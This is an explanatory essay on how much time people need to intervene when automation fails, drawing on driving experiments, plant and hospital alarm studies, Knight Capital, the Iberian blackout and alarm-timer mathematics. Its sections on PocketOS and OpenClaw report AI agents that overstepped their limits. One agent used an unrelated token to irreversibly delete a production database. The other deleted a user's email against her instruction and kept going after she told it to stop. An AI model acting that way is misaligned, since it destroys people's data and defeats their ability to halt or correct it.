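Conditions explain part of the range. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. In another, where there was no hurry, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds. People also differ under the same conditions, and the distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses, as do the times operators need in nuclear control rooms.

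### Why people take longer when they have longer

Takeover time also depends on the length of the window. The table shows six experiments from the review in which researchers gave drivers windows of different lengths.

| Driving speed | Windows tested | Mean takeover times, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
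| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |

Drivers took clearly longer to take over when they had more time in four of the experiments, but their takeover times hardly changed in the other two. Even in the first experiment, extending the window from 3 seconds to 15 added only one second to the mean takeover time, so drivers still had most of the extra time left after taking over.

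The usual explanation is that an imminent collision triggers a quick, partly reflexive reaction, whereas a driver with a few seconds to spare can check the road before deciding what to do. The quick response is often worse. Liang and colleagues associate short windows with overreactions and poorer control of the car, and longer ones, up to a limit, with steadier driving and fewer accidents.

Measured takeover times are easy to misuse. If an experiment gives drivers three seconds and they respond in two, two seconds may still be too short for a safe takeover, because the drivers may have had to hurry. A driver who takes four seconds in a relaxed test might also have acted sooner in an emergency. An estimate of required time should therefore come from a situation of similar urgency and count only responses that were good enough to prevent the harm.

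Time pressure also increases mistakes. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, describe a study in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic within a time limit. Without AI help, their error probability was 20% with a five-second limit and about 15% with a limit of six or eight seconds. This fits the general pattern that extra time helps most when there is very little of it. These are first results from a recognition task, so they are weak evidence of how fast someone would steer or brake.

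### Hands on the wheel

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, wait for the first deliberate control input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

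The choice matters because moving one's hands is largely a reflex. Two studies in the review found that the time people take to get into position hardly changes between easy and difficult situations. A steering-wheel sensor would therefore record similar times on an empty road and in dense traffic, although the driver has much more to work out in traffic.

Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem. After a transition demand, the driver taking hold of the wheel is not enough for the system to switch off. It must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. But a person can look at the road without yet understanding the situation. In the 120 km/h experiment, drivers given seven seconds took control in under three on average, but the experimenters found that they had a poor grasp of the situation. The pilots in Indonesia likewise had their hands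 on the controls throughout and pulled back within seconds, without knowing what was pushing the nose down.

### Operators in a simulated chemical plant

Control-room operators usually have minutes rather than seconds to respond, but a quick first reaction is no better a guide to success there. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) asked 92 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant and used data from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups with different kinds of support and gave everyone three faults to handle.

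In the easiest scenario, an automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third began with a cooling fault, which set off a flood of alarms. The operator then had to keep the reactor from overheating until the test ended at 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant was supposed to have repaired the fault.

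The table gives the chance of success in each case, as estimated by a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the results.

| Support | Easy fault | Medium fault | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display, paper procedures | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Prioritised alarms | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| The same, plus advice from an AI system | 98% | 91% | 31% |

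The AI advice helped people deal with the first two faults faster, but did not clearly help during the alarm flood. The ranking of the four groups in the last column is uncertain. A second model put the AI group first, with 45%, and gave the group with prioritised alarms only 38%. In the raw results for the flood, only the improvement from the basic display to prioritised alarms was statistically significant. In both models, however, the flood was much harder than the other two faults, and the chance of success was close to one half at best with any of the four kinds of support.

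Amazu and colleagues also looked for signs in the control system's records that an operator would fail. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the best predictors. Reaction time, measured as the time until the operator switched the relevant control from automatic to manual, did not help predict failure. When they added questionnaire answers, the operators' own rating of how well they understood the situation was also a strong predictor.

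An operator who loses control of a reactor sets off more alarms, so the number of alarms is partly an effect of failure, and the experiment cannot show how much of the failure the alarms caused. The students' failure rates are also unlikely to match those of experienced staff. The finding about reaction time is more relevant to accident investigations, where people often ask how quickly the operator first did something. In this experiment, reaction time did little to predict whether the operator would succeed.

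### Alarms that rarely matter

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than they need to act on. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work for a total of 210 hours and checked each alarm from the patient monitors. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, about 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had encountered in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

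*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), a larger study by the same group, covered more than 550 hours of video and nearly 12,000 alarms, only 50 of which required action. Unlike the earlier study, it found that the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable effect on response time. Nurses did respond faster to patients whose earlier alarms had required intervention, in about 5.5 minutes compared with 10.7 for other patients. They responded to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms in just over a minute.

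The evidence that unnecessary alarms slow people down is therefore mixed, at least over two hours. The second study suggests that nurses judge an alarm's urgency from its type and the patient's history. This is a reasonable way to divide their attention when only one alarm in more than 200 matters, but it means that an emergency with an ordinary-sounding alarm could wait ten minutes. A designer would be badly wrong to assume either that nurses respond at once to every alarm or that ten minutes is the fastest they can respond.

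### Milford Haven

When alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, the length of the overall window is no longer a good guide to whether an operator could have prevented the harm. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's investigation, an electrical storm disturbed the plant in the morning. A valve then stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up where it should not have. About five hours after the disturbance began, a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.

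Five hours is far longer than the usual planning minimum of 20 to 30 minutes. But in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, which is about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each one.

HSE found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the displays gave operators no good overview of the process. It also criticised how the operators had been trained to handle a long, stressful disturbance. To judge whether they had enough time, one would have to know when a competent operator could have picked out the important information, not just when the first relevant alarm occurred.

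### Delays before the response begins

Some delays hardly show up when researchers test people who are alert and expecting something to happen. One is *startle*, the involuntary reaction to a sudden, unexpected event, which can interrupt a person's thinking for several seconds. KNKT believes that MCAS startled the crews. A test pilot who has just read the plan for the session is much less likely to lose time this way.

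*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, also declines over time. In laboratory experiments since the 1940s, people have begun to miss signals within the first half hour. In the larger hospital study, response times grew by about 15% with each hour of a shift, from six minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. Declining vigilance could explain this, but so could tiredness or a growing workload.

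Automation that nearly always works adds a further delay. People reasonably turn to other things, and when the automation fails they first have to find out what the process has been doing. Amazu and colleagues describe these operators as "out of the loop". The driver who was reading when the car signalled them to take over has the same problem. A test that begins with an attentive person therefore measures only the last part of the time people need to respond.

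### Why a window based on the average fails many people

Suppose a designer sets everyone's window to the mean takeover time of the older drivers who had been reading, which was 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these drivers' times follow a lognormal distribution, like the tank operator's, the same calculation gives the share of them who would be late.

| Window | Late |
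|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 42% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1% |

If the window equals the mean takeover time, two in five drivers are late. The share is below half only because the slowest drivers pull the mean above the median. Nearly everyone in this group takes over within ten seconds, but that time ends at the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, when the driver still has to avoid whatever lies ahead. One study in the review found that drivers needed at least four more seconds at that point to keep collisions below a chosen rate. If the manoeuvre takes four of the ten seconds, six are left for the takeover, and 16% of this group would be late.

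In the experiments the review covers, researchers recommend windows of between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended windows leave an average of six seconds after the driver has taken control, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The review warns that windows can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Other alarms involve the same trade-off. But in eight of the eleven experiments, the researchers recommended the longest window they had tried or an even longer one. These experiments could not have shown that a longer window was unnecessary, so the six-second average may well be too low.

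### The case for fixed windows

Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed window can suit all drivers and situations. One study they cite found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. They would prefer the car to predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer. This could help the slowest drivers most if the prediction is good, but if the car underestimates the time needed, the window could be shorter than the fixed one it replaced. They consider sensors that track a driver's hands and feet well tested for this purpose, but say the evidence for eye-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors is still emerging.

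A fixed window has practical advantages. An authority can test whether a car waits ten seconds before it begins to stop, and refuse approval if it does not. A rule that the car must wait "as long as the driver needs" would be much harder to test, because the result would depend on which drivers took part. A fixed window also gives trainers the definite target they need. A plant can time its crews against a ten-minute limit, find the steps that take too long and repeat the drill until the crews are fast enough. After an accident, investigators can check in the records whether the system gave the operator the required time.

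A fixed window can still be the wrong length. Boeing tested its fixed figure of three seconds, but with a simpler failure than the one the crews faced. A regulator can reduce this risk by setting the window from the slow end of the measured responses, and by requiring tests with unprepared people and every alarm that would sound in the real event. It can also treat the window as a minimum, so that a system may give a slow operator more time. Regulation 157 already does this, since the car normally may not begin to stop before ten seconds have passed.

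## What happens when the automation acts faster than a person can?

Software can finish an action before anyone has read a message about it. When the harm comes from a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a file, stopping the system afterwards doesn't help. But if the harm accumulates for as long as the process runs, an operator who stops it late still prevents further harm.

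The tank combines the two. Nothing spills for the first minute, and then the spill grows every second. The earlier calculations counted an operator as too late if any liquid went over the rim, so they treated someone who was five seconds late the same as someone who never came. That is reasonable if the first litre could start a fire, but if the liquid is water, an operator who is five seconds late still prevents most of the flood.

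### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent (the tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent came across a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't realise that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The request deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

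Crane writes that this took nine seconds, and elsewhere calls it "a 9-second API call". An API is the interface through which programs send each other commands, so the figure seems to be the duration of the deletion request. It doesn't include the time the agent spent looking for a token, and it doesn't measure the time between a warning and the harm. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, mentions an alarm. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation.

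A developer did not have nine seconds to intervene because, as Abdelwahab explains, the API ran such a deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. The last chance to stop it was probably before the request went out, so a developer who was watching and pressed stop after three seconds would most likely have halted the agent without saving the database.

Someone could have interrupted the agent earlier, while it was searching for a token, but only by following its work closely enough to see where it was heading. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane went through the session log, concludes that the agent worked far faster than he could review. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it. The project's written rules told the agent not to run destructive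 commands unless a user asked for them, but did not make it wait for approval before running one.

### How irreversible was it?

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

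Railway restored the database from offsite backups, which it keeps in case a data centre fails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that the data was back within 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. If both are right, the customers spent most of the two days waiting for the right person to take up the problem. The disruption kept growing after the deletion, so a faster response would have reduced it.

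Railway's API worked as designed when it made the deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that the same API call deleted data permanently and at once. Deletions that people made through Railway's web dashboard already had a 48-hour recovery period. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that the company extended this period to API deletions after the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The customer now has two days to notice and reverse the same mistake, even though the agent acts as fast as before.

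*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents from two public databases and concludes that what a person can stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the model. In one incident, a chatbot kept declaring its love to a journalist, who could close the window. In another, a coding agent deleted a database, and a company founder found out only afterwards. The paper separates "no timely intervention" from failed interventions and handovers, because what the user could have done differs in each. The databases contain only reported incidents, so they can't show how often agents leave people no time to intervene.

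### A formula for harm that accumulates

When harm builds up at a steady rate, a multiplication gives the total:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (detection time + required time + stop delay)

*Detection time* runs from the start of the harm until the operator receives a signal, which is when required time begins. The *stop delay* runs from the operator's command until the process halts, and if the command fails to take effect, the harm continues. If some time passes before the process does any damage, as with the tank, that time must be subtracted from the total in the brackets.

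The formula has no deadline, and every minute saved prevents the same amount of harm, whether it comes from a better alarm, a quicker operator or a faster switch. Faster automation raises the rate of harm, so a process that runs twice as fast does twice the damage during the same response time. If the harm comes from a single irreversible act, extra speed can leave the operator no chance to prevent it.

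### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, reconstructs what happened.

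In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders carrying the marker activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop it and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

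The router generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion.

These figures give a rough rate of harm: $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff had received a clear signal after two minutes, taken five more to decide to disconnect the router, and needed one minute to do it. The loss would have been:

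$10.2 million × (2 + 5 + 1) = about $82 million

This response would be far too late in the tank calculations, but it still saves about $378 million. The actual loss after eight minutes would probably have been lower than this estimate implies. Knight's own trading moved prices, so later trades may have cost it more than earlier ones, and the rate of loss also rose when a repair attempt went wrong.

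### The emails before the market opened

Knight had a chance to avoid the loss entirely. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending a group of employees automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The missed server caused these emails. The group had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

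Knight's staff received 97 emails over an hour and a half. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that employees generally did not read them when they came in. Under the process industries' definition they were not alarms, because nobody had decided that they needed a timely response or what that response should be. They did contain useful information, and the SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses. Someone who knew what Power Peg was and read the first email would have had 89 minutes to act, but the people who received the emails had no particular reason to open them.

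### Why 45 minutes was too short

Within moments of the start of trading, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, so users had to know it already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

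Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but those servers also contained the old function. Without the new code, further customer orders activated that function, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

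The time required depended on what the staff were trying to do, although the formula treats it as a single quantity. Even 45 minutes was not enough to repair the router safely, because they had to discover that one server was different and that an old function had become active again. They did not use the 97 emails that named this function. A few minutes might have been enough to stop the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, since the staff only had to recognise that it was behaving erratically.

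However, a broker that disconnects from the market can't carry out its customers' genuine orders. An engineer who hopes to find the bug in the next two minutes may well decide to wait, and may decide the same two minutes later. The SEC found that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With that guidance, they wouldn't have had to make the decision from scratch while the firm lost $10 million a minute.

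### The Iberian blackout

Knight's losses grew more or less steadily, but some failures speed up as they spread. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage exceeds a set limit. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their disconnection pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

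ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on the official investigation, gives times for all but the last of these events. The last comes from the trade site Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Seconds since first major disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | 19 |
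| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout | 32 |

The grid lost 355 MW in the first 19 seconds, then another 1,655 MW in about one second. The steady-rate formula would badly mislead an operator here, because the loss by the tenth second gave little idea of the loss by the twentieth.

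Spanish operators could lower the voltage by manually connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils, to the grid. This helped steady the voltage until 12:32. At that point about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, partly because operators had needed to disconnect reactors during earlier spells of low voltage. The panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time.

ENTSO-E gives no figure for how long the switching takes, so the margin is unknown. It also depends on the starting point. The first marked voltage swings came at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, but they did not indicate that a cascade would begin at 12:32:57. Operators had managed the slower changes that morning with manual control. After the first major disconnection, they had 24 seconds before the peninsula was cut off from its neighbours. That is very little time to recognise a type of blackout that,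 according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, Europe had never had before.

### When speed prevents harm

Automation can also prevent harm that a person would be too slow to stop. An automatic stop removes the operator's required time from the formula, and it would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at a steady rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. If an automatic halt had then taken one more second, the loss at the average rate would have been around $300,000, compared with $82 million for the prompt human response in the worked example. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its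 trading groups.

However, automatic action has to suit the fault. Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the grid is short of generation. On the day of the blackout it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. The generators' automatic protection had driven the cascade, and the panel found that many of the protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

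Even so, this is weak evidence for leaving voltage control to people. The unused reactors might have helped if a controller had connected them automatically, and Enlit, an energy news site, reports that the panel's recommendations cover automatic activation of such equipment. The lines to France disconnected two seconds after the Iberian grid fell out of step, before operators could have discussed it, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The rule for automated cars similarly leaves the response to imminent collisions to the car.

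## How much time does the interface take, from sensor to stop button?

Even when an operator has a minute or more, interface delays use up part of it, both before the alarm appears and after the operator acts. For the tank operator, 15 seconds of delay raised the chance of being late from 8% to 21%.

### From the sensor to the alarm

Control systems read most sensors at intervals. If the tank's system reads the level once a second, the average wait between the level passing the alarm mark and the next reading is half a second. With one reading a minute, the average wait would be 30 seconds, half the time the tank takes to overflow.

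A single reading can also be misleading, so many systems combine several before they sound an alarm, for example by using a moving average. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, simulated a measurement that became abnormal partway through. Comparing each reading with a limit gave 39 false alarms and 263 missed alarms. Averaging the last eight readings eliminated the false alarms and cut the missed ones to 31, but the alarm came six seconds later because the average at first still included readings from before the fault.

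The other common method is the on-delay introduced earlier. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* explains that an electric motor briefly draws a large current whenever it starts, so a simple high-current alarm would sound at every start. With an on-delay, the alarm sounds only if the high current lasts, as it does in a sustained overload.

### How a delay timer trades false alarms for time

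In a digital system, an on-delay amounts to a count. The alarm sounds only after n consecutive readings over the limit, and a single reading below it sends the count back to zero. Adnan judges such a timer by three measures:

- The *false alarm rate* is the share of readings during normal operation at which the alarm is on.
- The *missed alarm rate* is the share of readings during a fault at which the alarm is off.
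- The *average alarm delay*, or expected detection delay, is the average time from the start of the fault to the alarm.

Other researchers define the same terms slightly differently. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) counts an alarm as missed only if a faulty sensor never set one off, so a late alarm adds to the delay but not to the missed alarm rate. Published rates for two systems are therefore comparable only if they use the same definitions.

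For the tank, let p be the probability that a ripple puts one reading over the mark while the true level is still below it. If the readings are independent, the probability of two such readings in a row is p × p, and the probability of n in a row is p multiplied by itself n times. Suppose the alarm switches off at the first reading below the mark. It is then on exactly when the last n readings were all over the mark, so:

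false alarm rate = pⁿ

Now let q be the probability that a reading is over the mark once the true level is. By the same reasoning, the alarm is on for a share qⁿ of the readings during a fault, and:

missed alarm rate = 1 − qⁿ

If p is the probability that a reading is above the mark in normal operation, a new false alarm begins with probability (1 − p)pⁿ at each reading, because one reading below the mark must be followed by n above it. If q is the same probability after a fault, the alarm takes an average of (1 − qⁿ) ÷ [(1 − q)qⁿ] readings to sound when the count starts from zero. Adnan's full formula also allows for fluctuations above the mark just before the fault, which can count toward the n and shorten the delay.

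Suppose p is 10%, q is 90% and the system reads the level once a second. The table shows the delay from Adnan's formula, counted from the first reading after the level passes the mark.

| Readings required (n) | False alarm rate | New false alarms per day | Missed alarm rate | Average alarm delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7,776 | 10% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 0.1% | 78 | 27% | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8 | 41% | 5.8 s |

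Without a timer, the alarm would be useless because it would go off falsely about five times a minute. Requiring five readings reduces this to less than one false alarm a day but uses up about a tenth of the tank's time to harm. Few operators would object to that tradeoff, given how people respond to alarms that are usually false.

Five readings at one-second intervals span only four seconds, but the average delay is 5.8 seconds because a low reading restarts the count. Adnan therefore rejects the common belief that a ten-second timer delays an alarm by ten seconds. The delay also depends on the noise and the limit. If the limit is so high that only half the readings during a fault exceed it, getting five in a row takes about a minute on average, as long as the tank takes to overflow.

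The missed alarm rate rises with n because the alarm switches off at every low reading and needs another full count to come back, so an operator would see it flicker. Designers can prevent this with an *off-delay*, which keeps the alarm on until several consecutive readings are below the limit. If switching on and switching off each take three consecutive readings, the missed alarm rate falls from 27% to 0.3%. The false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% because each false alarm stays on longer.

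All these figures assume that readings are independent, which may not be true of real ripples. If one wave keeps the surface high for several seconds, five readings in a row are little better evidence than one, and the actual false alarm rate is far higher than pⁿ. Reading the sensor more often without increasing n makes this worse. Adnan also assumes independence and acknowledges that the assumption is restrictive.

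Adnan's design method is to find the smallest n that keeps errors within their limits and the largest n that keeps the delay within its limit. Suppose the tank's owner will accept up to ten false alarms a day and a delay of up to three seconds. Four readings would give about eight false alarms a day, but the delay would be too long, at 4.1 seconds. Three readings would be fast enough but would give 78 false alarms a day. No timer of this kind meets both requirements, so the owner has to relax one of them or get steadier readings, perhaps by shielding the sensor from ripples.

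### When is the delay worth it?

In hospitals, a short delay before an alarm sounds can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews studies in which a 15-second delay cut false low-oxygen alarms by 60%. Among 6,701 trauma patients, a two-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms, and a five-second delay 49%. Fifteen seconds matter little if a nurse takes ten minutes to respond to an ordinary alarm, as many did in the study described earlier, but they would use up a quarter of the tank operator's available time.

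False alarms can do harm as well as take up attention. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms a monitor for AI-controlled robots can raise before acting on its alarms does more harm than good. In one test, that limit was a false alarm rate of about 1%, but the researchers had tuned the monitor for 5%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Makers of automated vehicles have faced the same problem. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a built-in delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

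### Finding the right screen

After the system raises an alarm, the operator may still have to look for the details. In older nuclear control rooms, every gauge and switch has a fixed place on a panel and is always visible. Digital control rooms put many of them in windows that operators have to open.

Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, compared traditional panels with digital screens using timings from simulators of two similar nuclear plants. An observer logged when operators finished each step of starting up a turbine, which gave 253 timings for the traditional panels and 179 for the digital screens. Operators took longer with the digital screens overall, and clearly longer to find information and to operate controls. Steps that consisted only of moving to another display took 29.67 seconds on average (standard deviation 15.5).

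This is weak evidence that the screens themselves were slower. The operators had trained extensively on the traditional panels, but those using the digital screens had had only one short session. The digital-screen group was also slower at giving and receiving instructions, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. Ulrich and Boring describe their data as inconclusive and do not argue against digital screens, which can bring scattered information together and save the operator a search. The study also did not time responses to alarms. But one 30-second navigation step would use half of the tank's time to harm, so a designer should count the steps between an alarm and the control that stops the process.

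In a timed rehearsal, time spent navigating the interface counts towards the operator's required time because the operator does the clicking. But the layout causes this delay, and a shortcut from the alarm to the control could remove it without any change in the operator.

A confirmation dialog on a stop button delays the stop. The dialog may still be sensible if an accidental stop would be dangerous or expensive, but it has little benefit if the operator can simply restart the process. Before a dangerous action, such as the deletion at PocketOS, a dialog gives a person time to intervene.

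### Half a second in a remotely driven car

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in both directions between a car and its remote driver. For steering commands, they put motion sensors on the driver's steering wheel and the car's, and measured the time between the first wheel starting to turn and the second. For the video, they switched on a light in front of the car's camera and timed how long it took to appear on the driver's screen. They took more than a hundred measurements on each of two commercial mobile networks in Luxembourg, with the car parked.

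The total averaged 499 milliseconds on the 5G network, divided roughly as follows:

| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | 120 ms |
| Network carries the video | 15 ms |
| Computers process the video and the screen shows it | 58 ms |
| Steering input and command processing | 25 ms |
| Network carries the command | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The network accounts for 25 milliseconds, about 5% of the total. Using 5G instead of 4G reduced the typical total by 18 milliseconds. The camera and the steering mechanism account for nearly 80%, but the researchers could not time either directly, so they estimated both by subtracting the other parts from the total.

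Designers of remote driving systems typically aim for a total delay of 100–150 milliseconds, according to Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*. The Luxembourg car took more than three times as long. Cauchi and colleagues drove a car around Modena, Italy, and sent its video by roadside radio and 5G at the same time. The radio was faster in 96.7% of their comparisons, but the car had to rely on 5G wherever it was out of the radio's range. They caution that the camera and the encoding and decoding of the video can add significantly to the network delay.

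A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during a half-second interface delay. The delay is a serious problem for someone steering continuously, because every correction comes late, but it adds little to the several seconds that someone who only has to respond to an alarm may need to take over.

Companies that run driverless taxis report shorter delays, but for a different job. Waymo says that its remote staff answer questions from the car and do not drive it, and that the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) collected figures from other companies as well. May Mobility reported an average of 100–140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from the car to the staff and 80 in the other direction, so doubling either figure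 would give the wrong round-trip total. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures, and no federal standard limits the delay.

### OpenClaw and the messages that did not stop it

Remote control of an AI agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with transmission speed. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

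Yue reported that she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The screenshots show it running commands to clear the inbox anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her later message telling the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

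The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue believed that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. This would explain why the agent started deleting emails without permission, but not why it continued after she objected.

Other people suggested that her wording was the reason. PC Gamer (2026) cites a reply to Yue saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and notes that her screenshots never show the word on its own. Yue did admit to a "rookie mistake", but she meant her overconfidence after the tests, not her choice of words.

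OpenClaw's records partly support this explanation. According to its notes, a test version numbered for the following day added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that trigger an abort (OpenClaw, 2026). So at least two of Yue's three commands were probably not on the list when she sent them. Her other command, "Stop don't do anything", is on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, but the notes do not show when it was added.

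The settings determine how OpenClaw handles a message that is not on the list. According to the current *Command queue* documentation, the software by default passes a new message to the model only after the current tool commands have finished. The model then reads it as part of the conversation, and the software does not force the run to end. This documentation is from months after the incident, so it may not describe the version Yue used.

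The public evidence for the incident comes almost entirely from Yue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one news report of her posts. No full log is public, so it is unclear when each message arrived or how many emails the agent deleted after it. If her account is right, she noticed the problem and objected within about a minute. Reacting faster would have helped little while her messages had no effect. A different word might have helped, but an operator under pressure should not have to guess which plain English commands the software recognises.

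### Sent, received, stopped

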